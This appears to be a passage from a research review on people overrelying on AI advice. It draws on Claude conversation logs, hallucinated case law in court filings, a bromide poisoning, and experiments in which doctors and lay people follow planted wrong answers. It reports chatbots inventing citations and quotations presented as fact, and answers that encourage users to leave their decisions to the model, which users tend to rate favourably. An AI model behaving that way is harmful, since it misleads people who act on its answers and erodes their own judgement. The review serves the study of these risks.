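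More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one step of the human ratings. That is a loose standard on a four-step scale, because it counts the two as agreeing when the model rates a conversation "mild" and a person rates it "moderate", and the study's broader rates depend on where the line between those two ratings falls. The first filter kept almost 90% of the conversations that deserved a moderate or severe rating and discarded the rest.

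Severe ratings were rare. The most common was for reality distortion, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,100 of the 1.5 million. Moderate ratings were more common and varied widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe rating of some kind, compared with about 5% of those on health and wellness and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up around 40% of all use.

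Users most often left actions to Claude in their personal relationships, followed by their careers. They also did so often in financial matters, and less often in legal, medical and academic ones. This order partly reflects what people talk to Claude about, so it does not mean that they take more care over legal decisions than personal ones.

The researchers also looked for signs that a distortion had actually occurred, such as a user returning to say that they had sent the message and regretted it. They found signs of actual action distortion in 0.018% of conversations, or about 270. In 0.048%, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief. They found no signs of distorted value judgements. They treat these figures as lower bounds, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

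### How these ratings differ from delegation

Sharma and colleagues' ratings do not establish whether someone delegated a decision. The categories concern whether a user's beliefs are true and whether their choices fit their values, while delegation concerns how the user handled the answer. The man with the cough who closed the app and flew had delegated the decision, but his conversation would probably have rated "none" in every category, because the model gave him sound information in reply to a single question. If a woman tells Claude that it knows better than she does, then talks the matter over with her sister for an hour, her conversation could get a higher rating even though she did not delegate the decision.

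Ratings on the action scale also depend more on how widely a person relies on the model than on how much is at stake. "Severe" means leaving many decisions to the model across different parts of life. Someone who asks once how to divide a pension and follows the answer exactly might therefore rate lower than someone who asks every evening what to text back.

Logs also leave out what the user did next, including most verification, which happens outside the system. Sharma and colleagues saw each conversation without the user's other chats, phone calls or browser tabs. They couldn't tell from a log whether a user who replied "perfect, I'll send this" rewrote the message first, or whether one who said nothing pasted it in unread.

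Users' ratings are little help in finding the bad cases. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got more approval than average. Approval was also above average where the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. It fell well below average only where users had acted on the model's advice or judgement, which they often said they regretted. People evidently like being told that they are right, and do not realise when a belief they hold is false.

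These ratings matter because AI companies have long used human feedback in training. To see whether training would reward such answers, the researchers tested a preference model, which scores a chatbot's replies during training, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering responses. Picking the replies it scored highest barely changed the share of disempowering ones, so the preference model neither encouraged Claude to take over people's decisions nor discouraged it from doing so.

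In the same feedback data, the share of interactions rated moderate or severe rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise also occurred within the highest-risk subjects, so more people asking about personal matters does not fully explain it. The people who leave feedback may have changed, or users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, and the researchers could not separate these explanations.

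### What people ask chatbots about

Other studies of logs are more informative about whether people bring consequential questions to AI systems, the first link in the argument. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted messages by topic and found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. Tutoring and teaching accounted for about a tenth of all messages, which makes education one of the largest uses. A count by topic doesn't distinguish pupils who want help understanding an essay question from those who want an answer to hand in.

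Anthropic used a narrower category, closer to decision-making, of conversations in which people asked what they specifically should do in their personal lives. It sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered for unique users, which left roughly 639,000. About 38,000 of these, or 6%, fit the category. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice. Is that prudent?* reports that 27% of them were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance. Some concerned medication doses, infant care or credit card debt, and some users said they asked Claude because they could not afford a professional.

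On these figures, around 1.6% of the sampled conversations asked what to do about health and 0.7% asked what to do about money. Both figures probably understate how often Claude's answers influence such decisions, because Anthropic left out requests for objective information. For example, someone who asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller wants a fact but may well act on it right away.

### Invented citations in court

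Court filings are among the few places where using AI answers without checking them regularly leaves a visible trace. LLMs sometimes hallucinate, meaning they present invented information as fact. This is hard to spot in most subjects, but lawyers can check whether a cited case exists, and opposing lawyers have a strong incentive to do so. A brief that cites a non-existent case is therefore strong evidence that whoever filed it did not verify the citation.

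The best-known record of these filings is *AI Hallucination Cases*, an online database run by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. He generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. The database listed 99 cases in May 2025, according to *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession* (Hiltzik, 2025), and 2,334 in late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Some of that growth probably reflects better searching, since Charlotin had started the collection only a month before the first count and relies partly on tips.

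Most of the cases come from the United States, where court records are easier to search. The US accounted for 1,116 of the roughly 1,600 cases recorded at the time, followed by Canada with 173, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

People without a lawyer file most of these documents. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports an analysis by the company LawDistrict in which 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), by the barrister Matthew Lee, provisionally attributes 64% of its 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18% to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee's collection is looser than Charlotin's because it includes suspected and disputed cases.

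Lee warns that his figures do not show which group makes more errors. Nobody knows how many filings each group prepares with AI. At a law firm, a colleague or clerk may also catch an invented case before it reaches the court, a check that a tenant fighting an eviction alone probably lacks.

The database appears fairly accurate about who filed what. Stanford CIS (2025), a law and technology centre, compared the 117 US entries tagged as involving lawyers or their staff with the court orders. It found that two concerned people representing themselves and one was a duplicate.

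LawDistrict also sorted 3,609 individual errors by type. Of these, 53% were citations to cases that do not exist, 26% were wrong descriptions of real cases, and 20% were quotations that do not appear in the judge's opinion. A lawyer who confirms only that each case exists would catch the first type and miss the other two.

### How a lawyer comes to file a fake case

The six invented citations mentioned earlier come from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York against an airline. The airline had asked the court to dismiss the claim, and the passenger's lawyers needed precedents to oppose dismissal. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so they asked ChatGPT. It supplied at least six decisions that did not exist, with quotations and internal citations, and the lawyers put them in their brief.

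When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the passenger's lawyers stood by them. They submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which also came from ChatGPT and contained more false citations. In June 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. According to Charlotin's summary, the judge penalised them less for the original error than for failing to check the material and then refusing to back down.

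Overreliance and dishonesty are hard to separate here. Filing the brief was delegation, but standing by its cases after two warnings went beyond that, and the judge found that the lawyers had consciously avoided the truth.

A Louisiana case from 2026 is a clearer example of failed verification, because a law clerk caught the first errors, which were invented quotations in a draft that a lawyer had used Claude to write. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them instead of checking independently, as the clerk had. He believed the result was accurate and filed the brief without reading it through. The Straits Times reports that the judge found seven quotations that were either missing from the decisions cited or misrepresented, fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

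Lawyers caught citing invented cases do not always stop. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented precedent, promised that it would not happen again, and then cited more non-existent cases in the next sentence of his filing. He can hardly have been unaware of the risk, so warnings alone probably won't stop the practice.

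### When the error reaches a ruling

Invented material sometimes gets past judges, who are supposed to be the last check on what lawyers file. In June 2025, an appeals court in Georgia threw out a judge's order in favor of a party whose citations were apparently made up by AI. Belanger (2025), in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says*, describes it as seemingly the first known ruling of its kind.

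In a Mississippi case from the same year, a federal judge issued a temporary order blocking the state's restrictions on teaching about diversity in public schools. The order cited an appeals decision that did not exist, misidentified the parties, quoted invented passages of the legislation and relied on declarations from fictitious people. The court acknowledged that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool, but called the errors clerical and said they had not affected its core reasoning. In October 2026, the federal appeals court for the region rejected that explanation, set aside a later injunction in the case and gave the case to a different judge. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), a law firm's account of the decision, also describes an Oklahoma judge who admitted using ChatGPT to research an order that cited two non-existent cases.

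The Mississippi judge may have thought of the draft as the clerk's work. When a draft passes through several people, each can reasonably assume that someone else has checked it.

### A case of bromide poisoning

Medicine has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer, so harm from unchecked advice usually comes to light only if a patient becomes ill and mentions the chatbot. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes such a patient, a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. He did not at first report taking any medicines or supplements. Within a day of admission he was hallucinating and increasingly paranoid, and after he tried to escape, doctors placed him under an involuntary psychiatric hold.

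Blood tests pointed to bromide, which doctors once used as a sedative and which is chemically similar to the chloride in table salt. When the man improved, he said he had read about the harms of salt, noticed that the advice was always about cutting sodium, and decided to try cutting out chloride instead. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre; the top of the normal range is 7.3. He spent three weeks in hospital and was still stable without medication two weeks after leaving.

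The man was still thinking for himself. The experiment was his own idea, and he drew on his college studies in nutrition. But he seems not to have checked whether bromide was safe to eat in place of salt. A pharmacist or a poisons line could have told him that it is not.

It is uncertain how much ChatGPT was at fault, because the doctors never saw the man's conversation with it. He recalled reading that bromide can replace chloride, but the doctors thought this substitution was probably meant for other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that OpenAI responded by pointing to its terms of use, which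 tell people not to rely on ChatGPT's output as a sole source. This leaves checking to users, who may not realize that an answer needs to be checked.

### Counting incidents

The bromide case is also in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. Ibrahim and colleagues tried to estimate how many of its entries involve overreliance. They used three LLMs to search the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents from 2015 to 2025 for cases where people had trusted an AI system without adequate checking or supervision. They counted only the 147 incidents (11%) that all three models flagged. These involve AI systems of every kind, not only LLMs.

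The 11% figure is rough. One of the researchers labelled 100 of the incidents by hand, without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with the models on 78. Kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researcher agreed with about 70% of the models' overreliance labels.

The models also missed cases. The published rates imply that the researcher found overreliance in 11 of the 63 sampled incidents that the models had not flagged. If that rate held for the other 1,192 incidents in the database, the models would have missed around 200, more than they found, and the true share would be closer to a quarter than a ninth. But the paper describes half the sample as coming from incidents labelled as overreliance, then reports that share as 37% in its results, so neither estimate deserves much weight. Ibrahim and colleagues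 recommend using the labels only to describe broad trends.

### Why these counts are not rates

An unchecked answer enters one of these collections only if it was wrong, somebody noticed, and somebody recorded it. The number of recorded cases is therefore roughly a product:

recorded cases = answers people act on × share unchecked × share of those that are wrong × share noticed × share recorded

The collections count only errors that went unchecked, so they don't show how often people use AI answers without checking them. Charlotin told Hiltzik that he can only cover cases where people got caught. A lawyer who pastes in twenty citations without reading them has delegated just as much as the lawyers in *Mata*, but will never appear in his database if all the citations are real and relevant.

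Dividing the number of documented cases by all cases filed does not show how often lawyers file AI research unchecked. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by Clio, a company that sells software to law firms, compares more than 955 documented US cases of invented citations with roughly 40 million cases filed since the start of 2023, or about one in 41,000. That suggests that invented citations, or at least the detected ones, are a small problem for the courts as a whole. Charlotin, who has built a commercial tool for detecting them, also told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. But nobody knows how many of the 40 million involved AI, or even a written legal argument. To measure how often AI research goes unchecked, a researcher would need to start with a sample of filings prepared with AI and find out what the lawyers did with each citation.

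The same problem makes the recent decline hard to interpret. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Lawyers may have started checking more, but Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. Independent evidence supports his explanation. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* reports that researchers gave old test prompts to 20 models, and the newest almost never cited nonexistent academic sources.

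The number of filings with invented cases can fall even when delegation increases. If filings with unchecked AI citations rose by 60% while the share of them containing an invented case halved, the number with invented cases would fall by 20%, almost exactly the drop between the first and third quarters. The trend may be the opposite in scientific publishing. Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher quoted by UA.News, says that invented references in papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use LLMs and some use older ones.

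If models keep improving, invented citations will become a less reliable sign of whether lawyers check AI's work. Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that subtly hurt the client. If a brief cites only real cases but leaves out the client's best argument, the judge has nothing to flag and the opposing lawyer has no reason to mention the omission.

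## Experiments on whether people catch wrong AI answers

Court files and incident databases contain only errors that somebody noticed. Experiments avoid this because researchers can plant wrong answers and count how many people reject them. Researchers can also give the same task to people without AI, to see how many would have got it wrong anyway. But most of the tasks involve puzzles or invented patients, so nobody is harmed if a participant accepts a wrong answer.

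### Puzzles and a chatbot that is sometimes wrong

Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* reports three experiments with 1,372 people, including a small online replication. Participants solved seven puzzles of a kind psychologists use to test whether people question their first instinct. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people instantly think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

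In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. For each puzzle, the researchers secretly set the chatbot to give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. People opened the chat on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, their answer matched the chatbot's 92.7% of the time if the chatbot was right and 79.8% if it was wrong.

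Some of these people would have made the same mistake without the chatbot. Those who worked alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right, and the chatbot's wrong answer was always the intuitive one. Someone who would have answered 10 cents anyway was counted as following the chatbot if it gave the same answer.

Even so, the chatbot seems to have changed many answers. People who opened the chat and saw a wrong answer repeated it 79.8% of the time, so they got the puzzle right at most 20.2% of the time. If they would have scored 45.8% on their own, about a quarter of their answers went from right to wrong. The real figure may be lower, because people who enjoy effortful thinking used the chatbot less, so those who opened it may have been weaker at the puzzles to begin with.

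Access to the chatbot still raised the average score. Across all puzzles, including those where they didn't open the chat, people with access got 71.0% right when the chatbot was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. That averages about 51%, compared with 45.8% for people working alone. On these figures, the chatbot would have had to be wrong nearly two-thirds of the time before people did better without it. This is partly because the puzzles were hard. People got most of them wrong on their own, so there were more wrong answers for good advice to correct than right answers for bad advice to spoil. On a task that people already do well, following the chatbot as readily could lower scores more than it raises them.

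People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers, averaging 77% against 65% for those without it. Their confidence did not fall significantly if the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

Press reports give different figures for how often people followed wrong answers, because the rate varied between experiments. The table counts only puzzles on which people opened the chat.

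| Experiment | Group | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| First | Everyone with the chatbot | 79.8% |
| Second | No time limit | 74.6% |
| Second | 30 seconds per puzzle | 72.3% |
| Third | No payment or feedback | 80.0% |
| Third | Payment and feedback | 57.7% |
| All three, plus the online replication | Everyone with the chatbot | 73.2% |

In the combined data, people rejected the chatbot's wrong answer and got the puzzle right 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. In the other 73.2% of cases, they gave the chatbot's wrong answer. Shaw and Nave classify all of these as cognitive surrender, but that would include people who thought hard and made the same mistake as the chatbot.

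In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit made people worse at the puzzles. Without the chatbot, 32.6% of people with the time limit got the right answer, compared with 46.9% of those without one. People with the time limit who used the chatbot at least twice scored 71.3% when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

In the third experiment, some participants received 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of wrong chatbot answers, compared with 20.0% for the other participants. They also followed right answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just less trusting of the chatbot. Wrong advice still lowered their scores, to 45.5% on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong from 64.2% on a puzzle they answered without it.

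Because Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, they could not tell which helped. Payment may matter less outside the laboratory, since someone asking about their own health already has a strong reason to want the right answer. Feedback is harder to supply, especially for decisions such as how to invest a pension.

The puzzles' wrong answers were unusually tempting, which probably made people follow them more often than they would in real decisions. But anyone could check a puzzle answer with a minute of arithmetic, whereas the man with the cough has no such test for whether he can safely fly. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, which gave people more chances to become suspicious than a mostly reliable one would. The experiments are good evidence that people often accept wrong answers they could easily have checked, but 80% is not an estimate of how often they would accept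 wrong medical or legal advice. Shaw says in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) that the next step is to study higher-stakes settings such as medicine, law and education.

### Advice about people's own lives

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their own health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the people who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

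That figure is less striking because 59.5% of the control group, who had chatted about hobbies, also said they had followed the advice they received. Some of them may have tried a suggested recipe or running route, and some may have said yes because they thought the researchers wanted to hear it. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that people may have misremembered or tried to give a good impression.

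People did not seem to become more careful as the stakes rose. The researchers used AI models to rate how consequential, how hard to reverse and how time-consuming each piece of advice was. These ratings did not reliably predict whether people followed the advice, and more than 60% of people followed even high-stakes advice. People who described the most serious problems followed advice least often, but 62% of them still did. The researchers did not assign people to high or low stakes, so other differences between the conversations could have hidden an effect of stakes.

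Giving the model participants' survey answers and personal details raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. The increase is small, but a chatbot that remembers months of conversation has far more information about its user.

The trial is stronger evidence that people act on AI advice than that they do so without checking it. Luettgau and colleagues planted no errors in the advice, and they filtered out the few replies that looked harmful. Participants had at least two weeks to talk to a friend or a doctor, and the published results don't show how many did. The advice had little effect on people's well-being. Those who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the control group immediately afterwards, but there was no difference by the follow-up.

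### The public and medical questions

When members of the public ask a chatbot about a medical problem, the error may begin with their question. In a *Nature Medicine* study by Andrew Bean of Oxford University and colleagues, people consulted an AI chatbot about invented medical scenarios. Riddle (2026), in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*, reports that participants identified the condition only about a third of the time and chose the right next step, such as going to an emergency department or staying at home, 43% of the time.

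Bean told Riddle that people did not know what to tell the model. Two participants described the same life-threatening condition. One wrote that it was the worst headache they had ever had, and the chatbot told them to go to an emergency department. The other left that out, and the chatbot recommended aspirin and rest, whereas a doctor would have asked how bad the headache was. Checking the answer might not have helped, because a search would have confirmed that aspirin relieves headaches.

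OpenAI told Riddle that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since addressed some of the concerns. Newer models may ask more questions before they answer, which would reduce this kind of error even if people checked answers the same way as before.

A persuasive explanation can make an AI's errors harder to catch. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment by Orson Xu and colleagues, published in August 2026. Almost 800 participants, ranging from lay people to primary care doctors, diagnosed skin conditions with help from an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language. Among lay people, these explanations improved accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. The doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong. Xu suggests that doctors can test an explanation against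 what they already know, while lay people may treat it as part of the evidence.

### Doctors and planted errors

Other experiments have found doctors less resistant. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

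About 70% of the doctors in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Three other doctors, who did not know which group anyone was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% in the group with unaltered recommendations and 73.3% in the group with planted errors. Doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points for the average score and 18.3 for the first-choice diagnosis.

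These averages probably understate how much each error hurt accuracy, because half of the cases in the second group contained no errors. If the errors affected only the cases they were in, they lowered the accuracy of the doctors' first-choice diagnoses in those cases by about 29 points, to about 62%. The doctors evidently caught or never consulted many of the wrong recommendations, but a drop from roughly nine in ten correct diagnoses to six in ten would be serious in a hospital.

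The comparison group in the trial had ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, so the trial does not show that the doctors would have done better without AI. The gap between the groups combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and only a third group working without ChatGPT could separate the two. *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026), a talk notice from the Saudi university KAUST, wrongly describes the comparison group as unassisted.

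An earlier experiment on mammograms found a larger effect. As *Augmentation or erosion?* recounts, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

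The AI product did not exist, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's treatment depended on the readings. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how many cancers radiologists miss because of AI. They do suggest that experience helps people resist wrong advice, but that experienced people still sometimes follow it.

Doctors may also overlook what an AI system has failed to flag. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

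In another experiment covered by the review, researchers gave doctors the same incorrect advice but attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. This is evidence against the idea that automation bias is specific to machines, at least when a doctor receives a single piece of advice.

#### How often doctors would have made the same mistake

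As with the puzzles, a doctor who agrees with a wrong AI suggestion might have reached the same conclusion without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation and suggested diagnoses, but the doctor could not see the suggestions in about half of the consultations.

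When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Most of the matches in the first group would probably have occurred anyway, so the 55.8% rate alone would overstate how often doctors followed wrong suggestions. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the study does not show whether seeing the suggestions had any effect on these errors.

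The assistant improved the doctors' results overall. They included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. However, the cases were deliberately difficult, and doctors in both conditions could not use their usual reference sources. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

#### Evidence in front of them

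Doctors sometimes keep trusting an AI system's classification even when patients' results contradict it. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) describes two experiments by Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues on a treatment for a fictitious disease. An AI system classified each patient as highly or weakly sensitive to the treatment, and doctors then saw the patients' results. In the first experiment, the treatment worked moderately well for both groups, but doctors judged it more effective for patients the AI had classified as highly sensitive. In the second, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, and doctors still failed to notice that it did not work.

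Lay people made similar mistakes in an earlier study by the same researchers. Medical training may not help much with this task, because it involved noticing a pattern across patients and the disease was invented. But doctors who prescribe according to an AI classification face the same difficulty. If they give more of a drug to patients in one category, they may take any recovery there as proof that the classification was right.

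### Good advice that people ignore

People who reject AI advice too readily also make mistakes. In a 2024 trial described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors complex written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only those sources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

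Doctors who copied GPT-4's answers would have done much better on these cases than those who used their own judgement. Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have prompted the model poorly, stuck to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with it, but they did not test these explanations. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* adds that doctors with GPT-4 spent an average of 519 seconds on each case and those without it 565 seconds, a difference that was also not statistically significant.

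The trial shows why the share of AI answers that people reject is a poor measure of good judgement. Shaw and Nave themselves say that deferring to a more accurate system can be the best choice. A better measure is whether people can tell the system's good answers from its bad ones. The trial doesn't show that doctors should copy the model, because a written case supplies the relevant facts, whereas in a consultation the doctor has to discover them, as in the example of the two headache descriptions.

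Whether people catch wrong AI answers may depend on how hard the answers are to check. In large randomised trials, AI has improved results on tasks where it points to a specific part of an image. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, cites a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 105,000 women. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. A radiologist can check a flagged area by looking at it again, but checking a proposed diagnosis may require much the same reasoning as making one independently. The review offers this difference in ease of checking as a hypothesis. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, likewise reports that people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify.

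#### A trial in working hospitals

The strongest evidence that doctors do not simply copy AI comes from clinics with real patients. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China either to talk to a chatbot before seeing a specialist or to go straight to the consultation. The chatbot asked about their symptoms, then wrote the specialist a report listing possible diagnoses and tests. The 111 specialists spent about 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations averaged 3.1 minutes for patients who had used the chatbot on their own, compared with 4.4 minutes for those who went straight to the specialist.

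Tao and colleagues then compared the specialists' notes on patients who had used the chatbot with their notes on patients who had not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart. The researchers also found no significant difference in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment. They regard this as compelling evidence that the specialists did not directly adopt the chatbot's content.

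That conclusion seems too strong. If the chatbot usually suggests what the specialist would have concluded, a specialist who copies it will write much the same notes as one who ignores it. This is consistent with the results, in which the chatbot and the specialists rarely disagreed. On diagnosis, the reports agreed with the specialists' notes in 66.7% of the cases reviewed and disagreed in no more than 5.7%, while the rest had no entry to compare. Many of the specialists also said they used the reports. Of the 111, 72 found the chatbot useful for making decisions, and 63 of those 72 especially valued its suggested diagnoses.

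The chatbot did not noticeably shift specialists' decisions overall in the trial, which is reassuring. But the researchers planted no errors, for ethical reasons, so it is unclear what a specialist with 15 seconds to read a report would do with a wrong one.

#### Law, finance and education

All the professionals in these experiments work in health care. The results do not carry over directly to judges, practising lawyers, financial advisers or teachers who mark essays, because their work differs in how easily they can check an answer and how soon they learn it was wrong.

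If the risk depends on how hard an answer is to check, it will vary within each of these fields as well as between them. A missing argument is harder for a lawyer to catch than an invented case. A teacher can quickly confirm that a pupil's essay contains the quotation praised in the AI's feedback, but has to read the essay properly to judge whether it deserves 62 or 68, which is the work the AI was supposed to save. A financial adviser can check a recommended fund's fees but not its future returns.

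To test this in law, researchers could give one group of lawyers AI-written research memos with planted errors, some in the citations and some in the choice of argument, and have another group write memos without AI. In education, teachers could mark the same essays with accurate, inflated or no suggested marks. Both experiments would need a group without AI, because lawyers overlook arguments and teachers disagree about marks even without it.

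### What helps people catch errors

Training is the easiest remedy for institutions to adopt, but the trials provide little evidence on how much it helps. The doctors in Pakistan still followed wrong advice after 20 hours of training. Because they had all been trained, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

According to KAUST's notice, AI training improved diagnostic accuracy by 27.5 percentage points in an earlier trial. This appears to be the trial in *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, in which all 60 doctors had received training. If so, training alone cannot explain the gain, and the trial did not isolate the effect of training.

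Explanations are an even less reliable safeguard. In Xu's experiment, explanations made lay people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Another experiment gave doctors a deliberately biased AI model for reading medical images. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that the doctors' accuracy was 61.7% with the biased predictions alone and 63.9% when the model also explained them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

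Having people decide before they see the AI's answer looks more promising. Columbia DBMI reports that both lay people and doctors in Xu's experiment deferred more when they saw the AI's recommendation first, and that the effect on doctors was particularly strong when the recommendation came with an LLM explanation. This supports having teachers mark each essay before they look at the model's mark. But if the doctors in the 2024 trial ignored GPT-4's good advice because they were attached to their first impressions, asking people to commit to an answer beforehand might make them more likely to ignore good advice.

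#### Warning signals and second opinions from other models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who ran the planted-error trial in Pakistan, have since tested a way to direct doctors' attention to doubtful answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), they asked 72 doctors with AI training to diagnose six written cases. All the doctors could consult a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each case, and three of the six recommendations contained planted errors. As warnings, half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating of the recommendation's accuracy with a red, amber or green light.

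Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or quite small. The researchers introduced both warnings together, so the result does not show whether doctors needed the benchmark figure, the light or both. It also does not show how much harm the errors still caused, because no group received error-free recommendations.

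The case-specific rating was the average of ratings from three LLMs of different families. In effect, other models were checking ChatGPT's advice, and this seems to have helped the doctors. But the test favoured this method. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other models were not particularly likely to make the same mistakes. In ordinary use, several models may share an error. A green light would then falsely reassure the doctor, and might make the error harder to catch than with no light.

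A panel may also give too many warnings. If the light often turns red for correct recommendations, doctors may learn to ignore it, as people do with other automated aids after repeated false alarms. A useful trial would therefore leave the models' own errors in place and record how doctors respond to both false and missed warnings.

### Whether using AI weakens the skill needed to check it

Most remedies assume that users know enough to recognise an error when they look for it. The experiments suggest that this knowledge matters. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than the least experienced, and Columbia DBMI reports that medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. If regular use of AI erodes skill, people will become worse at checking its answers.

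The main evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648.

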